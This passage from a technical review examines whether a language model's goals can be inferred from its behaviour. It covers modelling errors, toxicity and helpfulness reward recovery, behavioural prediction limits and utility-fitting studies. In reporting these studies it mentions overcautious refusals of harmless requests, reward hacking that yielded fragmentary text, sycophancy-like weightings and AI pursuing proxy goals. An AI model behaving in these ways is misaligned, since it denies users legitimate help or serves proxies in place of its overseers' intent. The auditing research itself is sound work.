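Freedman and colleagues tested this in four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from the set available to them, and a robot inferred the reward while assuming a different set. The researchers measured the robot's regret relative to one that knew the true set. The median regret was zero for all five kinds of error they tried, so the robot's behaviour often didn't suffer, but the means differed a lot. When the robot's set contained all of the person's routes plus a better one, the mean regret was 0.23. When the person lacked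 the best route and each set also contained routes missing from the other, it was 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7.

The worst results came when the person's choice was the worst of the options the robot assumed the person had. For example, a person whose only routes all crossed lava would pick the least bad one. If the robot assumed that the person could have taken other routes, all shorter and with less lava, it inferred that the person wanted long routes and lava.

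Something similar could happen with a language model. Suppose a company's filter deletes any draft that contradicts a customer or changes the subject, and makes the model try again. The model can then only agree briefly or elaborate on the customer's mistake. The observer doesn't know about the filter and thinks the model can correct the customer, change the subject or agree briefly. An accuracy goal gives a reward of 1 for correcting the customer, 0.5 for changing the subject, 0 for agreeing briefly and −1 for elaborating on the mistake. An inaccuracy goal reverses the sign of each reward.

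With β = 1.4, an accuracy-seeking model behind the filter agrees briefly 80% of the time, because that is the less misleading of its two options. The observer expects brief agreement 14% of the time from a model that seeks accuracy and 57% of the time from one that seeks inaccuracy. Each brief agreement therefore multiplies the observer's odds that the model seeks inaccuracy by about 4, and three in a row raise even odds to about 67 to 1.

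An elaboration would alert this observer to the error, since their model treats it as impossible. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set of options, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. That only partly helps here. If the observer adds elaboration to the options, a brief agreement multiplies the odds of inaccuracy by only 1.3, but each elaboration multiplies them by 21. The observer still reaches the wrong conclusion unless they find out about the filter. The observer in the peanut example also assumed too many options.

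Some errors about which options the person had cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from the actual set as from the set the observer assumes, and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. An observer can't count on this, because real restrictions usually work in one direction, as with filters, which remove options far more often than they add them.

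### Why the favourable bound is also true

Hong and colleagues proved that a small divergence between the true and learned channels guarantees a small error in the reward weights. This is consistent with the theorem about discount rates because the two results allow different sets of reward functions. The discount theorem allows every step to have its own reward, so the observer can add shaping without changing the fit. Hong and colleagues assume that the log-probabilities curve in every direction as the weights change, which rules out changes to the weights that leave the fit the same.

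In the clarifying-question example, suppose the observer assumes that the only reward is an unknown amount w for a correction, whenever it comes. The system discounts at 0.899 and has w = 1, so it values correcting at once 0.101 more than asking first. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.9 expects a difference of 0.1w and infers w = 1.01. The same error in the discount rate that allowed a complete reversal now raises the inferred reward by 1% and does not change the ranking of policies.

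Another reason the theorem about continuous models conflicts with the favourable bound is that the two measure error differently. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are 0.02 apart in Euclidean distance, so Hong and colleagues would count mistaking one for the other as a small error. The conflict disappears when the true weights are large compared with the bound, because the bound then also limits the angle between the inferred and true weights.

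Another difference is that Hong and colleagues bound the error for one true reward, given the divergence at that reward, while Skalse and Abate require a single guarantee that covers every reward the system might have.

### Limiting the candidate rewards

According to Skalse's thesis, neither assumptions about the system's true reward nor an algorithm that prefers simple explanations does much by itself to avoid the worst cases. Whatever the true reward is, shaping and redistribution can produce a very different one that fits equally well when the observer assumes the wrong discount rate or environment. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either, because if two distant reward functions produce identical behaviour, the algorithm must return the same answer for both, and that answer will be far from at least one of them.

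It can help if the true reward belongs to a restricted set and the algorithm considers only that set, because the troublesome pairs may not exist there. Any guarantee that held for all reward functions still holds on the smaller set, and some that failed may now hold. The thesis gives an example in which every run lasts two steps, only the second step earns a reward, and only the first choice affects how much. A wrong discount rate then has the same effect as a wrong β, which is harmless. Skalse describes this example as rather contrived, but it resembles a common arrangement for language models. If developers score only the finished reply, and the observer treats the whole reply as one choice, the discount rate has no effect.

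Other restrictions do less than they seem to. The thesis suggests that errors about the environment may matter less if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, because redistribution is then impossible. But the 2023 paper shows that a form of shaping survives this restriction, by adding

γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s)

to the reward for each action. The average depends on how likely each next situation is. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1,000 on the situation in which the user argues, an error of one percentage point in the chance of an argument creates a spurious reward of 9. The worst case is therefore still possible.

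Limiting the size of the rewards is more effective. If the reward at each step in the clarifying-question example must be between -10 and 10, the potential can't exceed about 11. A discount error of 0.001 then creates a spurious reward of at most 0.011. The limit helps less in long interactions, where a potential can build up over many steps.

Assuming a minimum size for the reward helps with small changes in the policy, provided the minimum applies after standardising. Before standardising, shaping alone could make a reward large enough to meet it. If the observer assumes that the assistant's rewards for correcting and going along differ by at least 0.5, then with β = 1.4 the assistant must correct either at least 67% of mistakes or at most 33%. Only an error of about 34 percentage points or more could make one preference look like the other. With three or more replies, the observer also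 needs a maximum size. Assistants with rewards of (100, 90, 0) and (100, 0, 90) both fail to correct the mistake only about once in 1.2 million replies, so a tiny error can hide the difference between them. With both limits, the Boltzmann model is separating for every ε, with some positive δ that depends on the limits.

These remedies all assume the restricted set contains the true reward. An observer who excludes it has replaced one modelling error with another, and the data may not reveal the mistake. A prior can soften the restriction. If the set contains the true reward with probability 95%, and the algorithm always chooses from that set when it can, a guarantee for the set holds with probability 95%.

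It is unclear how often real systems come close to the worst cases. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they use a strong definition of regret and assume unlimited data, and they call for experiments. The encouraging experiments by Hong and colleagues don't settle the question, because they infer a single number, which rules out shaping.

For language models, the effect of a modelling error depends largely on how the observer represents the reward. Bou and colleagues use a weighted sum of text features and treat each reply as one choice, so neither the discount theorem nor the environment theorem applies. Their method is still vulnerable to fixed habits, faint preferences and unknown filters, which are probably the more serious risks for that kind of audit. The two theorems matter more for an agent that acts over many steps, particularly if the observer fits a neural network that can give every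 step its own reward. Such a network is unlikely to learn a potential of 1,000 by accident, but a much smaller one may be enough to change the result. In the clarifying-question example, a potential of 2 reverses the ranking once the discount rate is wrong by slightly more than 0.1. Developers know the rate they used in training, but nobody can directly check how much a trained model discounts later steps.

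## How well does the method recover objectives that language models were trained on?

When researchers know a language model's training objective, the reward they infer from its outputs agrees with that objective on most comparisons of two replies but usually disagrees on a sizeable minority. In one of the more successful experiments, they agreed on which reply was better in 84% to 88% of cases. Most of these tests used simple objectives, such as avoiding toxic text, and gave the observer outputs from the same model before that training, so a real audit would probably be harder.

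### A reward for avoiding toxic text

Joselowitz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce text that a toxicity classifier would score as harmless. The true reward was therefore the classifier's score with its sign reversed. They then used a maximum-margin method to fit a linear reward to frozen features from inside the model. If x is the inferred reward of a non-toxic text minus that of a toxic one, the basic loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, so a wrongly ranked pair raises the loss by twice as much as a correctly ranked pair with the same gap lowers it.

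The latest version of the paper reports that the inferred rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Its abstract gives "up to 85%", but the error rates in its appendix imply about 75% and 85% respectively on the 500 test comments.

These figures compare the inferred reward with the dataset's own labels. Finding out what the model was trained on requires comparing the inferred reward with the classifier that supplied the training reward. For the larger model, the inferred reward and the classifier agreed on only 72% of test comments, while a failed run that labelled every comment non-toxic agreed with the classifier on 64%. On another 14.6% of comments, the larger model's inferred reward matched the dataset label and the classifier did not. These count as errors here, though they would be welcome in a toxicity filter,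 because the classifier's mistakes were part of the training objective.

The two models' rewards also erred in different ways. The smaller model's reward missed half of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless ones, while the larger model's missed 5% and wrongly flagged 26%. The larger model's reward separated the two groups more clearly, with average rewards about 2.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.9 for the smaller model's. Joselowitz and colleagues attribute the clearer separation to the larger model's better features, but they also penalised wrong rankings more heavily for that model, so size may not be the only cause.

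A single run of 60 passes fitting the smaller model's reward produced 60 reward functions, one after each pass. Eight classified comments about equally well but assigned quite different values, some heavily penalising toxic text and others strongly rewarding harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength, because a practitioner can pick the reward function that suits the application. But an observer who did this would be using their own preferences to answer a question of fact. Some of the ambiguity may be harmless, since adding a constant to every reward can turn a function that mainly rewards harmless text into one that mainly penalises toxic text, without changing how it ranks any two texts.

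The method failed on outputs from a model whose training had gone badly. Toxicity scores were nearly the same before and after that training, and the inferred reward for the smaller model classified everything as non-toxic. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such failures to diagnose poor training. Finding nothing was in a sense the correct result, because the training reward barely changed the outputs and so left almost no evidence in them.

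Training the original models again with the inferred rewards reduced toxicity about as much as training them with the true reward. For the smaller model, the share of toxic continuations fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2%. The larger model's result is weak evidence that the method recovered the objective, because the true reward had hardly any effect on that model either.

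### The Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues tested their Bayesian version of the method on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The true reward was again a toxicity classifier's score, and training included a KL penalty. The smaller models gave toxic continuations to between 12% and 26% of a set of high-risk prompts before training, and most of them did so for 2% or fewer afterwards.

For each prompt, the researchers paired a continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model with one from the baseline model. As features, they used the model's internal activations, averaged over each text. They repeated this for helpfulness, using an existing helpfulness reward model as the true reward.

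| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the trained model's text higher | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| Ranks a good text above a bad one | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The average rewards of toxic and non-toxic texts differed by 1.325 standard deviations (Cohen's d) at 1 billion parameters and 1.821 at 8 billion. If the rewards in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a random non-toxic text outscores a random toxic one about 83% of the time at the smaller size and 90% at the larger, close to the figures in the table. A larger model made toxicity easier to recover but made little difference for helpfulness, perhaps because a weighted sum of averaged activations can't capture what makes a reply helpful.

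The first row of the table shows how often the inferred reward correctly distinguishes which model wrote a text, which is slightly different from how well it agrees with the true reward. Most baseline continuations are not toxic even for high-risk prompts, so in many pairs neither text is toxic. The inferred reward can then separate the two texts only by other changes that training made, such as a blander style. A weight on blandness would raise this score even though the classifier never directly rewarded blandness.

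Bou and colleagues also report that the predicted probabilities for pairs are well calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.053 for the 1B model on toxicity. That error can't come from the same probabilities as the 0.752 accuracy, because each wrongly ranked pair has a squared error of at least 0.25, and getting about a quarter of the pairs wrong gives an average of at least 0.062. They rescaled some probabilities before measuring calibration, which may explain the difference. If so, the 0.053 is little evidence of how well calibrated the Bradley–Terry channel was as they fitted it.

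### What the shrinking posterior shows

The posterior shrank over the five rounds of updating. Bou and colleagues used the log-determinant of its covariance matrix as a measure of its volume. For the 1B model, this was −196 with one round and −897 with five. Because the model represents each text with 2,048 numbers, the typical standard deviation per weight was only about 16% smaller. Accuracy on pairs fell from 0.760 to 0.752, while the chance of ranking a non-toxic text above a toxic one rose from 0.80 to 0.83.

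A posterior also shrinks when the channel is wrong, as it does for the tactful assistant. Here, with a Bradley–Terry channel and a mean-field Gaussian, the best fit gives each weight a precision (one divided by its variance) equal to its old precision plus a non-negative amount for every pair. A weight's variance therefore can't grow, even if someone labels the pairs at random. Bou and colleagues propose treating any expansion of the posterior as a warning of conflicting data or misspecification, but the posterior can't expand when the fit has fully converged.

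They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data, and concluded that the auditor can tell when not to trust its own estimate. Most of this correlation follows from the linear reward. If σᵢ² is the posterior variance of weight i and φᵢ is the text's value for feature i, the variance of its reward is

Var[R(y)] = Σ σᵢ² φᵢ(y)².

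The researchers standardised the features to have a mean of zero across the training texts. A text far from that mean therefore has a high variance, regardless of what the observer learned about the weights from the pairs.

The variance is still useful for spotting unusual text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance ranked an affected output above an unaffected one 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 55% to 58% for the toxicity classifier's score. A simple measure of distance from the training data might do about as well.

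Retraining with the inferred reward is a stronger test, because training pushes the model towards texts that the reward scores too highly. Bou and colleagues trained the baseline model on the average reward from each round's posterior. The first round's estimate led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With estimates from the second round onwards, the model produced fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did under the true reward. Accuracy on pairs would probably not have revealed the first round's problem, since a single round scored slightly higher than five in their comparison.

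This is good evidence that the later estimates work as a substitute for the true reward over 20 tokens of text. It is weaker evidence that they have the same content as the true reward, because a reward that penalised rude words and one that penalised hostility could both produce fluent, harmless continuations. The observer also had a baseline model that differed from the trained model only in lacking the training being studied. Developers who sell access to a model often don't release that earlier version.

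### Why comparing with a baseline works

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, justify using a formula for preferences on texts that nobody chose between. Suppose training with a KL penalty of weight λ reached its optimum, so that the trained policy is the baseline policy π_ref multiplied by exp(R(y)/λ)/Z. Now shuffle one reply from the trained model with K replies from the baseline, all to the same prompt. If reply i is the trained model's, the probability of the whole set is

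[exp(R(yᵢ)/λ) / Z] × Π π_ref(yⱼ),

where the product runs over all the replies, including reply i. Only the exponential depends on i, so everything else cancels in Bayes' theorem:

P(reply i came from the trained model) = exp(R(yᵢ)/λ) / Σ exp(R(yⱼ)/λ).

With one baseline reply, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with α = 1/λ. The Auditor's channel is therefore correct if training reached its optimum and the reward can be written as a weighted sum of the chosen features, though neither condition is likely to hold exactly.

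The formula also shows why an accuracy of 75% on pairs need not be poor. Suppose a baseline assistant corrects half of all mistakes, the reward for correcting a mistake is 1 higher than for going along with it, and λ is 0.5. After training, the assistant corrects 88%. Half the time, its reply and the baseline's do the same thing and earn the same reward, so even someone who knew the true reward would have to guess which was which. Choosing the reply with the higher true reward, and guessing when they tie, would identify the trained assistant's reply just 69% of the time. An auditor who doesn't know this ceiling can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from their own inference.

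Beigi and colleagues used four baseline replies per prompt and a neural network for the reward. They tested the method on five known reward models, after training Llama-2-7B with each one. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. About nine tenths of the replies in the top 10% under the true reward were also in the top 10% under the inferred reward. The correlation was lowest for ArmoRM, a reward model that combines several objectives, which is consistent with complex objectives being harder to recover.

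More data helped only up to a point. In one set of tests, the correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, and stayed there with 100,000. Doubling the size of the reward network didn't help. The remaining error may come from a slightly wrong channel, or from parts of the reward that affected the model's replies too little to show up in them.

They then trained the baseline model on each inferred reward. GPT-4 judged the results and preferred the new model's replies to the original trained model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. A method that adjusts the model directly from the same pairs, without fitting a separate reward, did slightly better, so copying a model's behaviour well is weak evidence that an inferred reward matches the one the model was trained on.

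Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the inferred reward reproduces known flaws in the true one. They split the inferred reward into a sum of many features, few of them active in any one reply, and looked for features that were unusually strong in examples of reward hacking. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 such features, including needless caveats and restating the question. For an overcautious model, penalising the features they found cut refusals of harmless requests from 23% to 8%, which suggests that the features influenced the model's behaviour. The search needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of the flaw, so it works best when an auditor already knows what to look for.

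Beigi and colleagues prove that unlimited data would determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, provided the assumed channel from reward to output is correct. They don't bound the error when the channel is wrong. Their guarantee also depends on treating each reply as a single choice. *rePIRL* (2026) tries to learn a reward for every token an expert model generates. If those rewards are unconstrained, the ambiguity of potential shaping returns.

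### Bounds that don't assume a behavioural model

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove error bounds in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Instead of using a behavioural model, they have the observer set a limit, εₖ, on how much less reward system k earns than the best possible policy. The observer then keeps every reward function under which all the observed systems are within their limits. Rewards can't be negative and must sum to 1, which fixes their scale.

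Let d be a system's occupancy, the share of its discounted time that it spends taking each action in each situation, and let d\* be the occupancy of an ideal system. For any reward function that survives, the ideal system falls short by at most

‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε,

where the first term adds up the absolute differences between the two occupancies. The proof takes two steps. The observed system is within ε of the best by assumption, and since no reward exceeds 1, switching to the ideal system's occupancy can't lose more than the total difference. The observer may use whichever system, or mixture of systems, gives the smallest bound.

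For example, suppose an ideal assistant always corrects mistakes, and the observed one corrects 80%. If the true reward is 1 for correcting and 0 for going along, the observed assistant falls short by 0.2. With ε = 0.2, the surviving reward functions give corrections anything from 0.375 to 1. Under any of them, the ideal assistant would fall short by at most 0.25, which is below the bound of 0.6. Some of them slightly favour going along, so observing this one assistant isn't enough to determine which reply is better.

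Another of their bounds applies even when every observed system is far from ideal, as long as the systems have different strengths. Suppose the ideal system would fall short by more than δ under some wrong reward function. The observer can reject that function if one observed system has a limit within δ of its actual shortfall under a correct reward function, and lags at least slightly further behind the ideal system under the wrong function than under the correct one. That system's shortfall under the wrong function then exceeds its limit. If the observer can reject every such function this way, the ideal system falls short by at most δ under any reward function that remains.

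Methods that assume a behavioural model can do much worse on such data. Kim and colleagues construct datasets for which their own error bound is arbitrarily small, while the errors of a maximum-entropy estimator and a ranking-based one both stay above a fixed value. Those estimators tend to assign high reward to whatever the observed systems do often, including their shared mistakes.

Kim and colleagues scripted five demonstrators, each of which used one of five arithmetic tools correctly and made a dummy call in place of the others. They used the results to train a scoring model built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, then tested how often it ranked the correct sequence of calls above a nearly correct one. Their method succeeded 70% of the time on average, and 75% with all five demonstrators. The maximum-entropy method succeeded 32% of the time, below the 50% that a constant reward would get. The experiment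 shows that the inference can work despite imperfect behaviour, but because the demonstrators were scripts, it doesn't show that the inference can find a language model's goal.

The bounds also depend on the stated limits. In the assistant example, an observer who assumed a shortfall of at most 0.1 would rule out the true reward. An auditor who doesn't know a system's goal will rarely know how far the system falls short of it. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance, but this gives up the guarantee.

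### Honesty against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, took their channel from psychology. It describes how people choose polite words. In a typical scenario, someone asks what a speaker thought of their cake, and the speaker's true opinion is between one and five stars. The speaker chooses among eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The chance of phrase u when the true opinion is s is

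P(u|s) ∝ exp(α[ω_inf U_inf(u, s) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u)]).

This is a Boltzmann rule with three goals. U_inf is high when a listener could work out the true rating, U_soc is high when the listener would infer a good rating, and U_pre is high when the speaker seems to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness, φ, which runs from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure honesty). The inference estimates φ, α and the three weights.

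The researchers instructed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, to be kind or to balance the two, so each model's goal was known. Instructions to be informative raised φ and the weight on information, and instructions to be kind lowered both. These changes were consistent across companies and larger than in people given the same goals. On held-out data, the fitted parameters had an average squared error of 0.03. Parameters drawn at random, a fairly easy baseline to beat, had an error of 0.06.

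One of the recovered weights looks wrong. When the instruction was to "make someone feel good, rather than give informative feedback", the inferred weight on the listener's feelings was low and the weight on appearances was high. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern as a sign of sycophancy, and it may be one, but the models had only been told to be kind. An observer who read the weights literally would conclude that the models' goal was to seem kind rather than to be kind. A channel designed for people may attribute a language model's behaviour to the wrong goal, even when the weights change predictably with the model's instructions.

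Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights while training two open models, Qwen and Llama, on different sets of feedback. As they expected, feedback chosen for truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher weight on information than feedback that emphasised harmlessness. But the choice of starting model mattered more than the feedback. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. This channel has no baseline term, so its weights also reflect a model's habits from before the latest training.

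### Rewards written as code

A list of 2,048 weights is hard to read even when it is correct. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead recovers rewards as short Python programs. A language model is given recorded behaviour and writes several programs that should give high scores to situations an expert reaches and low scores to situations from random behaviour. The method shows the model where each program fails, prompts it for a revision and keeps the best versions. The recordings came from scripted bots, trained agents and people using phones, so *GRACE* has not yet recovered the goals of a language model.

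With eight expert recordings per task, the programs separated expert from other situations perfectly in all 20 tasks of BabyAI, a set of small grid puzzles. The researchers counted only the last situation of each successful run as an expert one, which helped the method by showing the observer when the system had reached its goal. The language model's knowledge of ordinary tasks also acts as a prior, which probably explains why so few recordings were enough but might hinder an auditor looking for a goal that nobody would expect. The method worked less well on a simulated humanoid robot, apparently because the language model interpreted long lists of numbers poorly.

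Sapora and colleagues then trained new agents on the recovered programs. In most of the selected BabyAI tasks, these agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But in a task about opening a matching door, they succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 79% under the true reward. The researchers found that a program can identify success correctly but give an agent too little guidance to reach it. In another task, they fixed this by prompting the language model to reward partial progress. This makes the program better for training, but the rewards the language model adds may not be part of the original objective.

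## Do inferred goals predict what a system does in new situations?

Goals inferred from a language model's choices predict similar choices well, but they often fail to predict what the model does in a different kind of situation. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) predicted seven models' choices between outcomes with an average accuracy of 94.4%, but offering the models the outcomes they seemed to prefer had no detectable effect on the quality of their work. Even knowing exactly what a system wants would not be enough to predict its behaviour, which also depends on its hidden beliefs about what its actions will cause.

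### What a known goal leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, set aside the ambiguity of rewards. They consider an AI that always takes the decision with the highest expected value of a known outcome Y, a number between 0 and 1. The observer has unlimited data on what follows each decision in the training environment, but can't see the internal model of cause and effect that the AI acts on.

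An AI is grounded in an environment if its internal model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows each decision there:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d,

where V stands for all the variables, P̂ for the AI's beliefs and P for the true probabilities. This is a generous assumption, since it makes the AI right about everything that the training environment could have taught it.

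Now suppose that something outside the AI's control fixes a variable Z at the value z. The preference gap between two decisions is the difference in the outcome that the AI expects from them:

Δ(d over d\*) = Ê[Y | do(z), d, c] − Ê[Y | do(z), d\*, c].

Here c is what the AI sees before it decides, and do(z) means that something set Z to z, rather than Z happening to be z. The AI prefers d if the gap is positive. The observer can't calculate the gap, because many internal models fit the training data and give different values for it. Bellot and colleagues call the AI weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because some alternative has a positive gap over it under every internal model that fits. They call it strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

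In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, so that as many patients as possible recover. There are five equally common types of patient, and each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. A second drug then becomes available that puts everyone at level 1. Two internal models fit the training data perfectly:

| Patient type | Level in training | Treatments that work in training | Treatments that work at level 1, first model | Treatments that work at level 1, second model |
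|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B | A |
| Recover with A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Recover with B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

In training, the AI prescribes B. For patients on the second drug, an AI with the first model still prescribes B, while an AI with the second model switches to A. The models agree about types 1 and 4, who were already at level 1, and disagree about the other three types, whom the AI never saw at that level. The observer, who knows the goal and every training outcome, still can't predict which treatment the AI will choose for patients on the second drug.

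The first theorem in the paper says exactly when the observer can rule out a decision d\*. For each decision d, let a_d be the share of training cases in which the AI saw c and Z was z, let m_d be the average outcome in those cases, and let u_d be the share of cases in which Z was something other than z. The observer can rule out d\* if there is some other decision d for which

a_d m_d / (a_d + u_d) > (a_d\* m_d\* + u_d\*) / (a_d\* + u_d\*).

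The left side is the lowest outcome the AI could expect from d, and the right side is the highest it could expect from d\*. The training data don't show how the cases counted in u_d would have turned out if Z had been z. The left side assumes that all those cases would turn out as badly as possible under d, and the right side assumes that they would turn out as well as possible under d\*.

If the AI sees nothing before deciding and Y is either 0 or 1, the condition reduces to

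P_d(z, Y=1) + P_d\*(z, Y=0) > 1.

To rule out treatment A, the observer adds the 40% of patients who were at level 1 and recovered with B to the 20% who were at level 1 and did not recover with A. The total is 0.6, which isn't enough. The corresponding total for B is 0.2, so the observer can't rule out B either. The AI's preference gap in favour of B could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. For an observer who had seen nothing, the range would be −1 to 1.

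The simplified condition cannot hold if z occurred in half or fewer of the training cases under every decision. If 90% of patients had been at level 1, and B had cured 90% of them and A only 20%, the total would be 0.81 + 0.72 = 1.53, so the AI would have to prefer B by at least 0.53, whatever it believed about the patients it never saw at that level.

Small errors in the AI's own beliefs widen the range. If its probabilities for the training environment may be off by 0.1 in total variation, the worst case for B falls from −0.4 to −0.6. Bellot and colleagues give −0.55, which they estimated by random sampling. They also prove that if the AI learns that the cause of Z has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, no matter how much training data there is.

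Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range of possible goals, and watching it in enough of them can solve the inference problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that applies when the observer knows the AI's goal and the AI adapts well to a full range of local changes in its environment, including changes that hide information from it. Under these conditions, the AI's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to the goal. The model is exact if the AI always adapts perfectly, and the possible error grows as the AI falls further short of that. An observer of a deployed system will rarely see anything close to the full range of changes.

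### When the AI pursues a proxy

Training may leave an AI pursuing a proxy, Y\*, that usually agrees with the outcome the observer records. Suppose the observer of the medical AI records a biomarker of recovery, while the AI pursues its own notion of health. The observer knows only that when the marker shows recovery, the AI's notion agrees with probability at least α. Bellot and colleagues show that the gap in favour of B is then at least

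α P_B(z, Y=1) − 1.

For α = 0.9 this is −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the AI pursued the marker itself. For α = 0, where the proxy might have nothing to do with the marker, it is −1, the lowest value a gap can have. The record of who recovered then gives no information about which treatment the AI will choose.

Another limitation, which the paper doesn't mention, is that the formula's value can never be above zero, so even α = 1 wouldn't let the observer rule out a decision. The assumption covers only patients whose marker shows recovery, and the AI might count all of A's failures as successes. If 90% agreement also held for patients whose marker shows no recovery, the observer could multiply both terms of the simplified condition by 0.9. In the case with 90% of patients at level 1, the total would fall from 1.53 to 1.38, and the observer could still rule out A.

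An error in an inferred reward function has much the same effect as a proxy, because in both cases the observer predicts behaviour from a different outcome than the one the AI pursues. To predict what the AI will do in a new environment, the observer therefore needs to know how the inferred goal might be wrong as well as what the AI believes.

### Asking a model what it believes

An observer can ask a language model for its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical cases in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They asked each model how likely a patient was to have an illness, and separately asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They then fitted a Boltzmann channel to find the relative penalties that the model seemed to assign to a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral.

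The beliefs matter because different costs can explain the same decision. Diagnosing an illness that has probability p is better than ruling it out if

p × cost of a missed illness > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

A model that diagnoses an illness when it assigns it a probability of 0.1 must treat a missed illness as more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the model actually assigned a probability above 0.5, treating the two errors as equally bad would explain the same diagnosis.

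The fitted costs implied the decision the model actually made in 61% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, while the costs the models reported when asked did so in only 24% to 60%. Some of the agreement was easy to get because the models almost always deferred in some settings.

Yamin and colleagues then gave the models accurate probabilities. If this had changed only the models' beliefs, the costs fitted earlier should have predicted how much their decisions would improve. Instead, the correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 after the researchers refitted the costs to the new decisions, but the refit used the same decisions they wanted to predict. The models now acted as if deferring was more costly, apparently because the prompt contained a number, so the inferred preferences had changed as well.

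### Utilities fitted to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that no developer had specified. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from 500 written outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, because models often favour the option in a particular position.

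They fitted a Thurstonian model, an older relative of Bradley–Terry in which each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so

P(x preferred to y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time.

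The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also expressed firmer preferences and had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for choices made by coin toss. Larger models came closer to maximising expected utility, in that their utility for a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that models use their utilities to make decisions, but the models were only saying what they would do.

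The best-known results are exchange rates. For each kind of good, such as lives saved in a particular country, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N) = a log N + b

to the utility of N units, then found the quantities of two goods with equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. These rates are very sensitive to errors in the utilities, because N grows exponentially with U. If a is 0.2, an error of 0.46 in utility changes the number of lives by a factor of ten. With the variances in the last example, a gap of 0.46 means choosing one outcome over the other only 68% of the time. A mild lean in the choices can therefore look like a shocking disregard for some people's lives.

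### Making an outcome slightly better

A utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without describing values that extend to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by changing the outcomes. They wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each of 100 statements from the earlier study, making seven-step ladders. They compared every step with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, so its chance of choosing the ladder statement should never fall as the statement improves.

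On average, only 59.5% of the curves passed, with a range from 10% to 80% across 16 model configurations. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they identified the better one 97% of the time on average. Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54%. With reasoning, these figures rose to 59% and 74%.

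The utilities still helped predict the model's choices. A simple predictor that used the step number was tested on pairs of held-out trials, one in which the model chose the ladder statement and one in which it didn't. It gave the first a higher probability 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the step numbers were shuffled. Prediction can therefore be good even with many reversals between neighbouring steps. This may also explain why the earlier study found so few cycles, since three outcomes picked at random from a varied list are rarely close enough in value for small inconsistencies to matter.

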